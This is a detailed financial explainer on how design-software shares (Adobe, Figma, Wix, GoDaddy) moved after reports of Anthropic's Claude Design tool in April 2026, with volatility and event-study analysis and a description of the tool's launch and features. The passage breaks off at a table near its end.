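# The fall in design software shares on reports of an Anthropic design tool, April 2026

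## What was reported on 14 April 2026, and about which companies?

On Tuesday 14 April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, would soon release a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an AI tool for designing websites and presentations. Shares of Adobe, Figma and Wix, which sell design and website software, each fell more than two percent on the news. Shares of GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and hosting, also fell. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 16 April and the tool, called Claude Design, the next day. The falls were small compared with the same shares' losses over the previous year, but they drew notice because they followed a short report about a product investors had not yet seen.

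### The Information's report

Stephanie Palazzolo, who wrote the story, relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the products. Wallstreetcn's later summary for Chinese investors, *Anthropic Launches New Product Again* (2026), credits "sources" in the plural. *ADBE, WIX, FIG, GDDY Stocks Fall* (Ashraf, 2026), written that afternoon for the retail investors' site Stocktwits, correctly cites a single person.

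That person said both products could arrive within the week. Anthropic meant the design tool for both technical and non-technical people. Users would describe what they wanted in ordinary language, and the tool would produce a presentation, a website, a landing page (a single web page built to win a sale or a sign-up) or a "product". Wallstreetcn took the vague term "product" to mean a complete product prototype, a mock-up of an app or site that people can click through and test.

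For investors in design companies, the news was mostly the design tool. The new model, Opus 4.7, was less surprising, since it would follow Opus 4.6 and was not Anthropic's strongest system. That was Claude Mythos. Reuters' *US software stocks fall as Anthropic’s new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026) had explained the week before that Anthropic restricted Mythos to about 40 companies, including Microsoft and Google, because it had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software. When Opus 4.7 came out, Anthropic conceded that it fell short of Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

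Palazzolo gave no price or firm release date for the tool, and no evidence of how good its output was. ProPakistani's *Anthropic’s Most Powerful Mainstream Model is Launching This Week* (2026) noted that technical details of the model were not public either. The blog VibeCodeHQ wrote that Anthropic might sell the tool separately, include it in existing subscriptions, or build it into an existing product such as Claude Code, its programming assistant. A tool that comes free with a subscription the customer already pays for is harder to compete with than one that needs its own budget. Wallstreetcn reported that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to comment, so a trader deciding whether to sell on Tuesday afternoon knew only the kind of product, its intended users and the rough release date.

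The report and the share falls both came on Tuesday 14 April, though some outlets later dated them to Monday the 13th. The first market headlines appeared at about 2 p.m. in New York, two hours before the stock exchanges closed, and at 3:49 p.m. Ashraf found the four shares trading 2 to 3 percent lower. Separately, on Monday the brokerage BTIG had begun covering Adobe and Figma with a neutral rating and no price target. It wanted to be more certain how AI would reshape creative work before recommending Adobe's shares.

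Mike Krieger, Anthropic's chief product officer, also resigned from Figma's board on Tuesday, and Figma disclosed the resignation to the US securities regulator, according to the TechCrunch article *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma’s board*. If traders saw the filing before the close, it may explain some of the fall in Figma's shares. Krieger's resignation had no bearing on Adobe, Wix or GoDaddy, so it cannot explain their falls.

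### Anthropic that week

Anthropic was still a private company in April 2026, and it was growing so fast that any new product it made was hard to dismiss. It said its annualized revenue had reached $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. More than 1,000 business customers were each spending over $1 million a year, twice as many as less than two months earlier. The Decoder's *Anthropic prepares Opus 4.7 and AI design tool* reports these figures, as well as a valuation of $380 billion in the funding round that closed in February and later offers from investors at up to $800 billion. At the February valuation, Anthropic was worth several times as much as Adobe, the largest of the four companies whose shares fell.

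### How software companies charge

These four companies mostly sell software as a service (SaaS), which customers rent by subscription and use over the internet instead of buying a copy to keep, as they once did. Design software is usually sold by the seat, a paid licence for one user, so a firm with fifty designers buys fifty seats. The seller earns more when that firm hires more designers, moves them to a more expensive plan, or buys seats for its marketers and programmers. If the firm needs fewer people using the software, the seller earns less, even if the amount of design work stays the same.

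AI features fit this arrangement badly because running a large model costs money each time someone uses it. A subscriber who prompts all day can cost the seller far more than one who logs in twice a month, although both pay for one seat. Sellers have responded by charging for AI credits, metered units that customers spend on AI features, instead of seats or in addition to them. Anthropic had the same problem with its own business customers. The Decoder reports that the company replaced a flat fee of up to $200 per user per month with a base fee of $20 plus charges for use, which could double or triple the bill for heavy users.

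In the coverage, an incumbent is an established firm whose existing product a newcomer may replace, and a frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains the most capable general AI models. In April 2026 the incumbents faced a newcomer that also supplied some of them. Figma's *Form 10-K* (2025), the annual report that American listed companies must file, states that the company's AI features relied mainly on models bought from other companies. Figma also offered its own app inside both ChatGPT and Claude. A better Claude model could therefore improve Figma's product while also strengthening a competitor.

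### The four companies

The table compares the companies. Revenue is for each company's 2025 financial year, and the share price falls are those Ashraf listed on the afternoon of the report.

| Company | What it sells | Main customers | How it charges | Revenue | Fall over 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | Photoshop, Illustrator, video and PDF software; marketing software | Creative and marketing professionals; office workers and consumers | Subscriptions, largely per user | $23.77 billion | 33% |
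| Figma | Shared online software for designing apps and websites | Product teams: designers, developers, managers | Per seat, with AI credits | $1.06 billion | 84% (since listing) |
| Wix | Website builder with tools for running an online business | Small businesses, the self-employed, web agencies | Subscription per website, plus payment and other services | About $2 billion | 60% |
| GoDaddy | Web addresses, hosting, email, website builder | Small businesses | Recurring fees per address or service | About $5 billion | 53% |

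Figma's 84 percent fall cannot be a twelve-month figure, because its shares only began trading on 31 July 2025. It must be measured from around the first days of trading, when enthusiasm for the new listing had pushed the price very high.

**Figma** had the business closest to the tool that Palazzolo described. It started with Figma Design, a browser program that lets several people work on the same screen layout at once, and has since added products for the steps before and after. Figma Slides makes presentations. Figma Sites, which was still in testing at the time of the annual report, publishes a design as a working website. Figma Make turns a written prompt into a working prototype or web app. Figma therefore already offered a counterpart to every output on Palazzolo's list, and two of these counterparts used AI, either as a central part or as a helper.

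Figma's customers can start on a free plan and upgrade to plans for small teams, whole businesses or large enterprises. Within a paid plan, the price depends on the kind of seat. Viewing and commenting are free, a "Collab" seat covers the whiteboard and slides, a "Dev" seat adds tools for turning designs into code, and a "Full" seat includes everything. In the last quarter of 2025, about two-thirds of Figma's monthly users were non-designers, including developers, product managers, marketers and writers. That breadth had helped Figma grow, but it also meant that a tool requiring no design training might be good enough for many of its users.

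In March 2026, a month before The Information's report, Figma was due to start enforcing limits on AI credits. Every seat, including free ones, would come with some credits, and users who ran out would have to buy more. Fortune (2026) called the change a critical test of whether Figma's spending on AI would turn into revenue growth. Figma had already warned shareholders in its annual report that competitors' progress in AI could harm its business, as could charging by something other than the seat.

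None of this had yet shown in Figma's sales. Revenue rose 41 percent in 2025, and Quartr's *Figma (FIG) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026) lists 13,861 customers paying more than $10,000 a year, including 67 paying more than $1 million. Net dollar retention for customers paying more than $10,000 was 136 percent, which means that the previous year's customers in this group were spending 36 percent more in total than a year before, even after accounting for those who had left.

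Figma had 521.7 million shares outstanding in February. At the 16 April share price of about $20.30, calculated from figures in Reuters' *BUZZ-Figma slides after Anthropic unveils Claude Design* (2026), the company was worth about $10.6 billion. Even after the long fall, investors were valuing Figma at about ten times its yearly revenue, which meant they were assuming years of further growth.

**Adobe** is a much larger and older business, worth roughly $100 billion at the same date, or a little over four times its revenue. That revenue grew 11 percent in the financial year to November 2025 (Adobe, 2026), and about 96 percent of it came from subscriptions. Adobe's annual report, available through edgar.tools, breaks down most of the subscription revenue by customer. Creative and marketing professionals brought in $16.3 billion, about 10.5 percent more than the year before, while business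 professionals and consumers brought in $6.5 billion, nearly 15 percent more. Adobe was growing faster among the less specialised customers, and Palazzolo's source had described a tool open to such people. The match is loose, because a good part of what Adobe sells to office workers is Acrobat, its software for PDF documents, and nothing in Palazzolo's report suggested that Anthropic was targeting Acrobat or professional photo and video editing.

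**Wix** sells to people who want a website without hiring anyone to build it. They choose a template or answer some questions, adjust the result on screen and pay a subscription to keep the site running under their own web address. Many also pay for extras such as online payments or booking systems. An AI that builds a website from a description competes with Wix's tools for creating a site, but it does not obviously replace the later services, which need someone to host the site, take the payments and keep both working.

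**GoDaddy** was the least directly exposed of the four companies. Its best-known business is registering domain names, which a site designed by Claude would still need. But it also sells hosting and a website builder to the same small businesses that Wix serves, and the two companies' shares moved similarly on Tuesday afternoon. Most reports that day named only the other three companies.

### Rivals without shares to sell

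Several of the products closest to the reported tool had no traded shares. Wallstreetcn named Gamma and Google Stitch as the products the tool would challenge. Gamma is a start-up whose software writes and lays out presentations from a prompt. Investors had valued it at $2.1 billion, according to VibeCodeHQ. Stitch is a free experimental tool from Google that generates designs for app and website screens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s New Design Tool Rivals Adobe and Figma* also described these two as under new pressure, along with the incumbents, Adobe and Figma. After the launch, TechCentral.ie's *Figma and Adobe shares fall after Anthropic releases design tool* (2026) added Canva, a private Australian company whose templates let people without design training make slides, posters and social media posts.

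Gamma and Canva were not publicly traded, so investors who thought on Tuesday that Anthropic was about to take business from them could not sell their shares on a stock exchange. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, but Stitch is far too small a part of it for the news to affect its share price. That left investors with shares of Adobe, Figma, Wix and GoDaddy to sell in response to the report, whether or not those companies stood to lose the most from the tool.

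## How far did the shares fall, and was it an unusual day?

By the close on Tuesday 14 April, Figma had fallen 4.0 percent, GoDaddy 3.2 percent and Adobe 1.9 percent. Wix probably lost between 3 and 5 percent. These were ordinary falls for such volatile shares. Based on their recent volatility, Adobe and Figma were likely to fall at least that far on about one trading day in five. Trading was heavier than usual, though, and prices seem to have turned down during the day, which fits a report that reached the market in the early afternoon. On Wednesday, Figma, Wix and GoDaddy all rose by more than they had lost.

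### Why the published figures differ

Published figures differ mostly because reporters checked the price at different times. An intraday fall compares the price at some moment during trading with the previous day's closing price, and it can shrink or grow before the day ends. A close-to-close return compares one day's closing price with the next day's. It is better for comparing different days because it doesn't depend on when someone checked the price.

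"More than two percent" is an intraday figure, but the fall lasted beyond the first reaction. Ashraf reported all four shares still down 2 to 3 percent eleven minutes before the close. *Figma and Wix shares tumble as Anthropic targets AI web design market*, from the market-news site AllMind, gives larger falls of 6 percent for Figma, 4.7 percent for Wix, 3 percent for GoDaddy and 2.7 percent for Adobe. These must also be intraday figures, because Adobe and Figma both closed above those levels. They were probably taken nearer the shares' lowest point of the day. At its low of $17.65, Figma was 7.9 percent below Monday's close.

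The closing prices are fairly secure. Adobe closed at $235.66 on Tuesday, down $4.45 from Monday's $240.11, according to ChartExchange's *Adobe Inc* (2026). Twelve Data's *Figma Inc. Class A Common Stock* (2026) shows Figma falling from $19.17 to $18.41. MarketBeat's *Figma (NYSE:FIG) Hits New 12-Month Low* gives the same low and a previous close one cent higher. It dates the low to Wednesday, but Figma never traded below $18.64 that day, so the low must be from Tuesday. GoDaddy fell from $81.95 to $79.32, according to both Stoculator's *GoDaddy Inc. (GDDY) NYSE* (2026) and Stock Alarm (2026).

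The "% Change" column in Twelve Data's table for Figma measures the change from the day's opening price to its closing price. Figma opened on Tuesday at $19.65, well above Monday's close, and the column shows a fall of 6.3 percent. That does not confirm AllMind's figure of 6 percent, because the two measure different changes. For 8 April, the same column shows a fall of 10.4 percent, though Figma fell only 5.0 percent from the previous close.

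The size of Wix's fall is uncertain because it depends on Monday's close, which is itself uncertain. Wix closed on Tuesday at $63.84, according to MarketBeat's *Wix.com (NASDAQ:WIX) Shares Up 9.7%*. If the 4.7 percent fall AllMind reported lasted until the close, the shares fell from about $67. But Adobe and Figma had each regained about a third of the loss AllMind reported by the close. If Wix did the same, it fell about 3 percent, from a little under $66. GoDaddy regained nothing, so a 4.7 percent fall for Wix is also possible.

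### The days before and after

The table gives closing prices for the eight trading days from 6 to 15 April, with the change from the previous close in brackets. A dash marks a day without a confirmed price.

| Date | Adobe | Figma | Wix | GoDaddy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 6 April | — | $21.43 | $84.25 (+2.8%) | $82.82 (+1.4%) |
| Tue 7 April | — | $21.21 (−1.0%) | $80.99 (−3.9%) | $83.28 (+0.6%) |
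| Wed 8 April | — | $20.15 (−5.0%) | $74.40, probably (−8.1%) | $80.82 (−3.0%) |
| Thu 9 April | — | $19.06 (−5.4%) | — | $80.94 (+0.1%) |
| Fri 10 April | about $225.50 | $18.15 (−4.8%) | — | $79.29 (−2.0%) |
| Mon 13 April | $240.11 (about +6.5%) | $19.17 (+5.6%) | $66 to $67, estimated | $81.95 (+3.4%) |
| **Tue 14 April** | **$235.66 (−1.9%)** | **$18.41 (−4.0%)** | **$63.84 (−3% to −5%)** | **$79.32 (−3.2%)** |
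| Wed 15 April | — | $20.33 (+10.4%) | $70.16 (+9.9%) | $82.33 (+3.8%) |

Wix's closing price for 6 April comes from Twelve Data's *Wix.com Ltd* (2026), and the one for 7 April from MarketBeat. The $74.40 price comes from an undated Yahoo Finance article, *Is It Time To Reassess Wix.com (WIX) After Its Steep Multi-Year Share*. The article mentions a 17.8 percent fall over seven days, which implies a price of about $90 a week earlier. That fits 8 April, because Wix had been buying back its own shares at $92 until 1 April. Wednesday's price is more certain, because Yahoo Finance's *Assessing Wix.com (NasdaqGS:WIX) Valuation After Mixed Earnings And Growing AI Focus* puts Wix at $70.16 after a one-day rise of 9.9 percent, which implies $63.84 on Tuesday.

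Figma's share price moved less on Tuesday, the day of The Information's report, than on any of the other five trading days between 8 and 15 April. It had fallen 14 percent over the three days from 8 to 10 April, as investors sold software companies generally, and then jumped on Monday. Tuesday's low was the "new 12-month low" in MarketBeat's headline. Because Figma had listed only the previous July, this was also the lowest price at which its shares had ever traded, but it was only eight cents below Friday's low.

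Wix did even worse, losing 21 percent between the close on 7 April and the close on 14 April, and the report can account for only a small part of that. GoDaddy was the exception, as its shares had held up better than the others the week before and Tuesday's fall was their largest of the eight days.

Tuesday's fall followed a rebound on Monday. Adobe lost less than a third of its Monday gain, Figma lost three-quarters, and GoDaddy lost almost exactly all of it. A trader who had bought on Friday and wanted a quick profit had a reason to sell on Tuesday whether or not Anthropic was about to release anything.

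### How unusual were the falls?

A 4 percent fall would be unusual for a large company with a steady share price but ordinary for a young company whose price moves a lot. To compare them, investors use volatility, the standard deviation of a share's daily returns, which measures how far those returns typically are from their average. Data services usually give volatility as an annual figure. Dividing it by the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year, gives the daily figure. This works because the variances of independent daily returns add, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of days.

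AlphaQuery's *Figma, Inc. (FIG)* (2026) puts the share's annualised volatility at 0.7366, or 73.66 percent, over the twenty trading days to 6 April. The daily figure follows:

0.7366 ÷ √252 = 0.7366 ÷ 15.87 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 percent a day

Tuesday's fall of 4.0 percent was therefore about 0.85 standard deviations. If returns followed a bell curve, the shares would fall at least that far on about 20 percent of days. The twenty-day window ends before the heavy selling of 8 to 10 April, so it probably understates how volatile Figma's shares had become by the time of the report.

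Adobe's shares are much less volatile, but they also fell less, so the result is almost the same. AlphaQuery's *Adobe Inc. (ADBE)* (2026) gives an annualised volatility of 0.3455 over the 150 trading days to 24 March. That is a daily standard deviation of 2.2 percent, so the fall of 1.85 percent was again about 0.85 of a standard deviation.

AlphaQuery's *Wix.com Ltd. (WIX)* (2026) gives Wix an annualized volatility of 0.7686, or 4.8 percent a day. Even the 4.7 percent intraday fall reported by AllMind is just under one standard deviation. The volatility figure covers trading up to 20 April, so the fall and Wednesday's rebound both push it up. But it would have to be much lower to change the conclusion. If Wix's normal daily movement had been 4 percent, a 4.7 percent fall would still be only 1.2 standard deviations. StockStory (2026), writing on 9 April, counted 27 days in the previous year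 on which Wix had moved by more than 5 percent, or about one every nine trading days.

GoDaddy had the most unusual day, although a design tool threatens it least. Its closing prices from the start of March to 13 April give a daily standard deviation of 2.5 percent, so Tuesday's 3.2 percent fall was about 1.3 standard deviations. If daily changes followed a bell curve, a fall at least that large would happen about one day in ten. Stock Alarm's prices, which go back to early February, show about the same frequency. GoDaddy had five larger falls in the 46 trading days before the report, including one of 14 percent on 25 February.

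These frequencies are approximate because share prices have more very quiet days and more extreme ones than a bell curve would have. All four falls were far too small for the difference to matter.

### Separating the shares from the market

Volatility shows whether a fall was large, but not whether the share fell because everything else did. Economists who want to isolate the effect of a piece of news use an event study. It compares the share's actual return with the return it would probably have had on an ordinary day when the market moved as it did. The difference is the abnormal return:

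abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rm)

R is the share's return on the day and Rm is the market's, usually the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500, which covers 500 large American companies. Beta (β) is how strongly the share usually responds to the market. A share with a beta of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5 percent when the market falls 1 percent. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return after removing the market's effect, and over a single day it is close enough to zero to ignore. Researchers estimate both from trading before the event, often over 100 days or more, so that the event doesn't affect the estimates.

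Those earlier days also show how far the share typically strays from the formula's prediction. By convention, an abnormal return is statistically significant if it is at least about twice that typical gap, and a smaller one could easily be noise.

Neither Ashraf nor AllMind compared the falls with the market's movement that day. The table below shows how much adjusting for the market would change the falls if the market fell 1 percent, stayed flat or rose 1 percent. Adobe's beta of 1.42 comes from Google Finance's *Adobe Inc* (2026) and Wix's 1.26 from MarketBeat. The betas for Figma and GoDaddy are assumptions, and Figma's is deliberately high. The table uses AllMind's figure of 4.7 percent for Wix's fall. The last column assumes that the market's daily standard deviation is 1 percent.

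| Company | Beta | Abnormal return if market −1% | If market flat | If market +1% | Needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe | 1.42 | −0.4% | −1.9% | −3.3% | about −3.3% |
| Figma | 2 (assumed) | −2.0% | −4.0% | −6.0% | about −8.4% |
| Wix | 1.26 | −3.4% | −4.7% | −6.0% | about −9.3% |
| GoDaddy | 1 (assumed) | −2.2% | −3.2% | −4.2% | about −4.6% |

Figma and Wix do not reach the threshold in any of the three cases because their prices were too volatile for a fall of this size to stand out. Adobe's fall was surprising if the S&P 500 rose by 1 percent or more on Tuesday, but a 1.3 percent fall in the index would explain all of it.

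A researcher could also replace the S&P 500 with an index of software companies, to test whether the design shares did badly compared with other software companies rather than with American companies in general. But suppose the report frightened investors about all software, and the software index fell 2 percent as a result. Adobe's fall would then look normal against the index, even though the report had caused it. Adobe is also big enough to be a noticeable part of many software indexes, so the comparison would partly be between Adobe and itself.

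The four shares often rise and fall together, so a day when they all fall is less unusual than it would be if they moved independently. Measured in standard deviations, the falls were 0.85 for Adobe, 0.85 for Figma, 0.97 for Wix and 1.27 for GoDaddy, a total of 3.9. If the shares were independent, that total would be almost two standard deviations below zero, and a fall at least that large would happen on about one day in forty. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the same total is only about 1.25 standard deviations below zero, which is roughly a one-in-ten day. The real correlation may have been higher. Figma's and GoDaddy's daily returns had a correlation of almost 0.9 between 7 and 15 April, although seven days are too few for a reliable estimate.

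So the size of the falls is weak evidence that the report did anything at all. The better evidence is in the timing.

### What the timing adds

Two minutes before the market opened on Tuesday, Adobe was trading at $242.08, up 0.8 percent from Monday's close. Figma opened up 2.5 percent and was up as much as 5.6 percent during the day. GoDaddy opened almost unchanged and was up as much as 2.1 percent. All three finished below Monday's close. Bad news known since the night before would normally have shown in the opening prices, so something seems to have changed while the market was open. The first headlines about Anthropic's tool came at about 2 p.m.

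Trading volume points the same way. In Twelve Data's figures, Figma's volume was about 1.7 times its average over the previous six sessions, and GoDaddy's was about 1.5 times its average. Twelve Data covers only a fraction of the market (it recorded 1.3 million Figma shares, while MarketBeat counted 23.6 million), but the comparison between days holds if that fraction stayed roughly steady. On Stocktwits, the number of messages about Figma was "extremely high", while the numbers for Adobe and GoDaddy stayed normal. Sentiment there was bullish on all three, and one user called the fall a signal to buy.

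This is a reasonable case that the report caused at least some of the selling, but not proof, because daily tables list a share's highest and lowest prices without the times they occurred. Figma's fall from $20.24 to $17.65, nearly 13 percent within one day, might have begun at 2 p.m. or at 11 a.m. Minute-by-minute prices would do much to settle the question. If the four shares dropped within a few minutes of the headline while software shares unrelated to design, such as payroll or security companies, did not, the report would be very hard to rule out as the cause. If all of them had been falling since noon, reporters may just have used the headline to explain a fall already under way.

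Krieger's resignation from the board may also have contributed to Figma's fall, and all four shares had risen and fallen sharply over the previous several days.

Wednesday's rebound is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of confidence. If investors had concluded on Tuesday that Anthropic's tool made Figma permanently less valuable, the price should have stayed down unless other good news offset it. Figma closed on Wednesday 6 percent above where it had closed on Monday, before the report. GoDaddy closed slightly above its Monday close, and Wix about 5 percent above its estimated Monday close. Investors may have decided they had overreacted, or a general recovery in software shares may have outweighed the effect of the report. The prices alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

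Wednesday also shows how easy it is to find a plausible explanation for a price change. Quiver Quantitative's *Wix shares jump nearly 10% as investors focus on massive buyback* suggests that the rise in Wix, which matches Wednesday's, was a delayed response to the company's share buyback. The buyback may have contributed, but Wix had announced its results almost two weeks earlier, and Figma, which had made no such purchase, rose even more on the same day.

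### What the falls were worth in dollars

Adobe had about 404 million shares, so a fall of $4.45 per share cut its market value by about $1.8 billion. Figma had 521.7 million shares, and a fall of 76 cents per share cut its market value by about $0.4 billion.

Google Finance (2026) lists 455 million Figma shares outstanding, but the market value on the same page, $11.36 billion at $21.32 a share, implies about 533 million. The smaller number probably leaves out a class of shares that does not trade on the exchange. Using it would reduce the estimated loss in Figma's market value to about $0.35 billion.

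Wix lost much less, around $0.1 billion in market value, though using its share count from before a recent buyback would overstate the loss. Wix (2026) announced on 3 April that shareholders had offered it 17.6 million shares in the buyback. Quiver Quantitative reports that the company accepted all of them, or 29.7 percent of its shares. That left about 42 million shares, worth roughly $2.7 billion at Tuesday's close. MarketBeat's valuation of $4.11 billion the next day appears to use the old share count.

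Together the three companies lost about $2.3 billion in market value on Tuesday, most of it Adobe's. Adobe had gained about $5.9 billion the day before, and Figma gained about $1 billion on Wednesday, more than twice what it had lost on Tuesday.

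## What did Anthropic launch three days later, and how did the shares respond?

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on Thursday 16 April 2026 and launched Claude Design, the tool The Information had described, on Friday 17 April. Figma's shares fell 7.0 percent on the day of the launch, more than they had on Tuesday, and Adobe's fell about 1.5 percent. Figma's shares fell again even though investors had known for three days that the tool was coming. They had more than recovered from Tuesday's loss by then, and Anthropic gave details at the launch that Palazzolo's source had not.

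### Krieger leaves Figma's board

On Tuesday 14 April, Mike Krieger told Figma he was resigning from its board immediately. Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram, had joined Anthropic in 2024 and Figma's board less than a year before he resigned, according to *Anthropic CPO leaves Figma's board*. American listed companies must file a notice when a director leaves, and in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), Figma said the decision was "not due to any disagreement" over its operations, policies or practices. Figma thanked Krieger and gave no other explanation.

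TechCrunch reported that Figma disclosed the resignation the same day. Figma's general counsel signed the notice on 14 April, but Boardroom Alpha and Intrinsic Alpha, two services that log company filings, give the filing date as 15 April. Figma may have sent the notice on Tuesday evening, which would make both accounts right, because the US securities regulator puts the next business day's date on anything that arrives after 5:30 p.m. Either way, the notice came after the stock market closed at 4 p.m. on Tuesday, so unless word got out earlier, the resignation cannot explain any of that day's fall in Figma's shares. Investors could first trade on the news on Wednesday, when the shares rose.

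Martin Peers of The Information called Krieger's resignation "Figma's Apple moment", a reference to the departure of Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, from Apple's board in the summer of 2009. The first phone running Google's Android software had come out 11 months earlier, and Google had introduced the Chrome operating system the month before. Both competed directly with Apple's products, and Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, gave that as the reason Schmidt left. Krieger left much earlier in the rivalry, three days before Anthropic released its tool, and Figma did not mention competition.

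US antitrust law restricts people from holding both jobs. Section 8 of the Clayton Act of 1914 bars anyone from serving as a director or officer of two competing companies above a certain size. A director sees unreleased products, prices and plans, and one who also helps run a competitor could pass these on or quietly steer the two companies away from each other's customers. The law applies even if nobody has done either. But it exempts companies whose competing sales are very small, and it can give a director up to a year to leave if the companies start competing after the appointment. So even if the law would eventually have forced Krieger to choose, it may not have required him to resign that week.

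### The release of Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on Thursday. The announcement was mostly about programming, but the model had also improved in ways that matter for design. It could take in images of up to 2,576 pixels on the long side, with more than three times as many total pixels as earlier Claude models could handle, which helps a model read detailed screenshots or the small print on a slide. The security company XBOW, which uses AI to operate computer screens, found that Opus 4.7 scored 98.5 percent on its visual sharpness test, compared with 54.5 percent for Opus 4.6.

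Anthropic also described the new model as more tasteful, and said it produced better interfaces, slides and documents. The evidence for this was weaker, since it came from Anthropic's own judgement and from early users' comments that the company chose to publish.

The price of Opus 4.7 stayed at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. But the model split text differently, so the same input could come to as much as 35 percent more tokens and cost that much more. This affected Anthropic's direct customers and software companies that buy Claude to run their own AI features. A company like Figma, which relies on bought-in models, could get better output but might pay more for it.

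Figma's shares traded between $19.31 and $21.28 that day and closed at $20.32, one cent below Wednesday's close, according to Twelve Data (2026). Adobe closed at about $248, calculated from figures Reuters published on Friday. That was 5 percent above its close on the day of The Information's report.

### How Claude Design works

Anthropic launched Claude Design on Friday as a "research preview", an early version that customers can use while the company is still working on it. VibeCodeHQ had wondered whether Anthropic would sell the tool separately, but Pro, Max, Team and Enterprise subscribers got it at no extra charge. Using it counted towards their plans' limits, which they could pay to exceed. For Enterprise customers the tool was off until an administrator turned it on, so many employees of large companies could not try it on the first day.

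Suppose a marketing manager at a software company uses the tool to make a landing page for a new product.

When a company first sets up the tool, Claude reads the company's code and existing design files and builds a design system from them, which is a standard set of colours, typefaces and reusable parts such as buttons and menus. Claude then applies it to every new project, so the manager's page should look like the rest of the company's website without anyone specifying the colours. A team can correct the system later or keep several, for example one for each brand.

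The manager starts by describing the page in ordinary language. They can also upload images, Word documents, PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets, point Claude at the company's code, or copy elements from the company's live website. Claude then produces a first version.

The manager can then ask for changes in the conversation, comment on a particular element, or edit the text directly. Claude also makes sliders specific to the design, which adjust settings such as spacing, colour and layout live. Once a change looks right in one part, Claude can apply it throughout the design.

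The manager can keep the page private, give others in the company a link to view it, or let them edit it and talk to Claude together in a group conversation. The finished page can be sent to Canva or saved as a PDF, a PowerPoint file or a standalone HTML (web page) file. If programmers are going to build it properly, Claude bundles the design and its instructions for Claude Code, where a single instruction starts the work.

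The Information's source was right about the main points. The tool made web pages, presentations and prototypes, and Anthropic offered it to professional designers and to founders, product managers and marketers with no design training. But Anthropic's list of export options did not include publishing a site at a public web address, so someone who made a landing page with Claude Design still needed a company such as Wix or GoDaddy to host it.

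Keegan notes in *Anthropic launches “Claude Design,” sending shares of Figma and Adobe down* that Claude could produce designs before the launch. Keegan argues that the separate app mattered because it signalled a new part of Anthropic's strategy for business customers, alongside Claude Code.

The tool works by writing web pages. Parrott (2026) explains in *How the product designer who built Claude Design uses it* that it began as a side project in late 2025, when Parrott was the only product designer on a team whose engineers were using AI to build features faster than one person could design them. Claude produced poor results when given screenshots and asked to design a feature, but did much better when asked to write HTML, because it was already good at writing web pages and a web page can do almost anything a slide, a PDF or a video can.

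This also makes prototypes quicker to build, because Claude writes a page that already works. In a traditional design tool, a designer has to draw every screen in every state and link them by hand to make a prototype that people can click through.

### What Anthropic has added since

Anthropic released the first big update to Claude Design on 17 June, the publication date of *Anthropic's design assistant now works better with its coding agent* (Bonifacic, 2026). Claude Design now checked its output against a customer's design system before showing it, and an administrator could approve one standard system and limit who could edit it. Users could drag, resize and align elements by hand. Programmers could start a design in Claude Code and move it back and forth between the two products, whereas the April version allowed only a one-way handoff.

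*Anthropic expands Claude Design with new connectors* (Tarre, 2026) also lists new links to other companies' products, including Adobe's and Wix's. Anthropic said the tool now used fewer tokens for the same result and made far fewer errors. The company had also made hundreds of stability fixes, which suggests that the April version was fairly unreliable.

Anthropic told Tarre's publication that more than a million people used Claude Design in its first week. That is a lot for a new design product, but subscribers could try it without paying extra, and the figure does not show how many came back or cancelled another subscription.

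By October, Claude Design was still in beta but ran inside ordinary Claude conversations, according to Digital Matters' *What Is Claude Design?* (2026). Anthropic is now closing the separate site, and its *Move from standalone Claude Design to Claude* gives the date as 14 December 2026, after which nobody can start new projects there. Users can transfer their design systems but not their old chats and comments, and they cannot yet edit a transferred design system by hand.

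The same page now lists the Free plan among those that include Claude Design, which required a paid subscription in April.

### What it does well and badly

Parrott gives the more useful account of the tool's limits. Parrott built the tool and was writing on Anthropic's blog, so the account is not an independent test, but a company has little reason to invent faults in its product.

Claude Design has no image model, the kind of AI that produces photographs and illustrations. It arranges text, shapes and pictures that the user supplies, or draws what it can in code, so TechCentral.ie's description of it at launch as turning text into "finished images" is misleading. Parrott calls it a poor fit for logos and advises people to bring their own. Parrott also recommends using Claude Code instead for software that is going to customers.

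Without clear directions about style, Claude defaults to a few looks that Parrott expects readers to recognise. This is a drawback for a company that wants to stand out from others using the same tool. Parrott suggests asking for ten versions at once and warns that only one or two will be good. Final touches, such as the size of a heading, are better made by hand, which also uses no tokens.

The tool works best in the early stages of a project. Parrott uses it to sketch ideas quickly, or to make 15 versions of a sequence of screens so that colleagues can choose between them. Few designers would have time to draw that many. If the tool is connected to an existing product's code, it can recreate the current screens fairly closely after a few tries, which gives the designer a realistic starting point.

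The published praise is hard to judge. TechCentral.ie reported that users had responded positively, but it didn't name any of them or describe any tests. Several of the recommendations on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Design*, come from companies that connect their own products to the tool. A more convincing test would have experienced designers do the same jobs in Claude Design and in Figma, and then have clients judge the results without knowing which tool was used.

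### The falls on launch day

Figma's shares opened on Friday at $21.02, well above Thursday's close, and rose as high as $21.45, up 5.6 percent from that close. They then fell as low as $18.61 and closed at $18.90, almost 12 percent below the day's high.

The published figures differ for the same reasons as Tuesday's. Reuters reported a fall of 6.4 percent while the market was still open, and TechCentral.ie later gave 6.9 percent. Twelve Data's closing prices give 7.0 percent. The 10.1 percent in its "% Change" column is again the change from the opening price.

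Adobe's shares followed the same pattern on a smaller scale. They rose as much as 2.4 percent, then were down 0.7 percent when Reuters checked, and closed down 1.5 percent, according to TechCentral.ie. That puts the closing price at about $244.50.

The table shows the closing prices for the week, with the change from the previous close in brackets. Wix's prices for 17 and 20 April come from AlphaQuery. A dash marks a day without a confirmed price.

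| Date | Event | Adobe | Figma | Wix |
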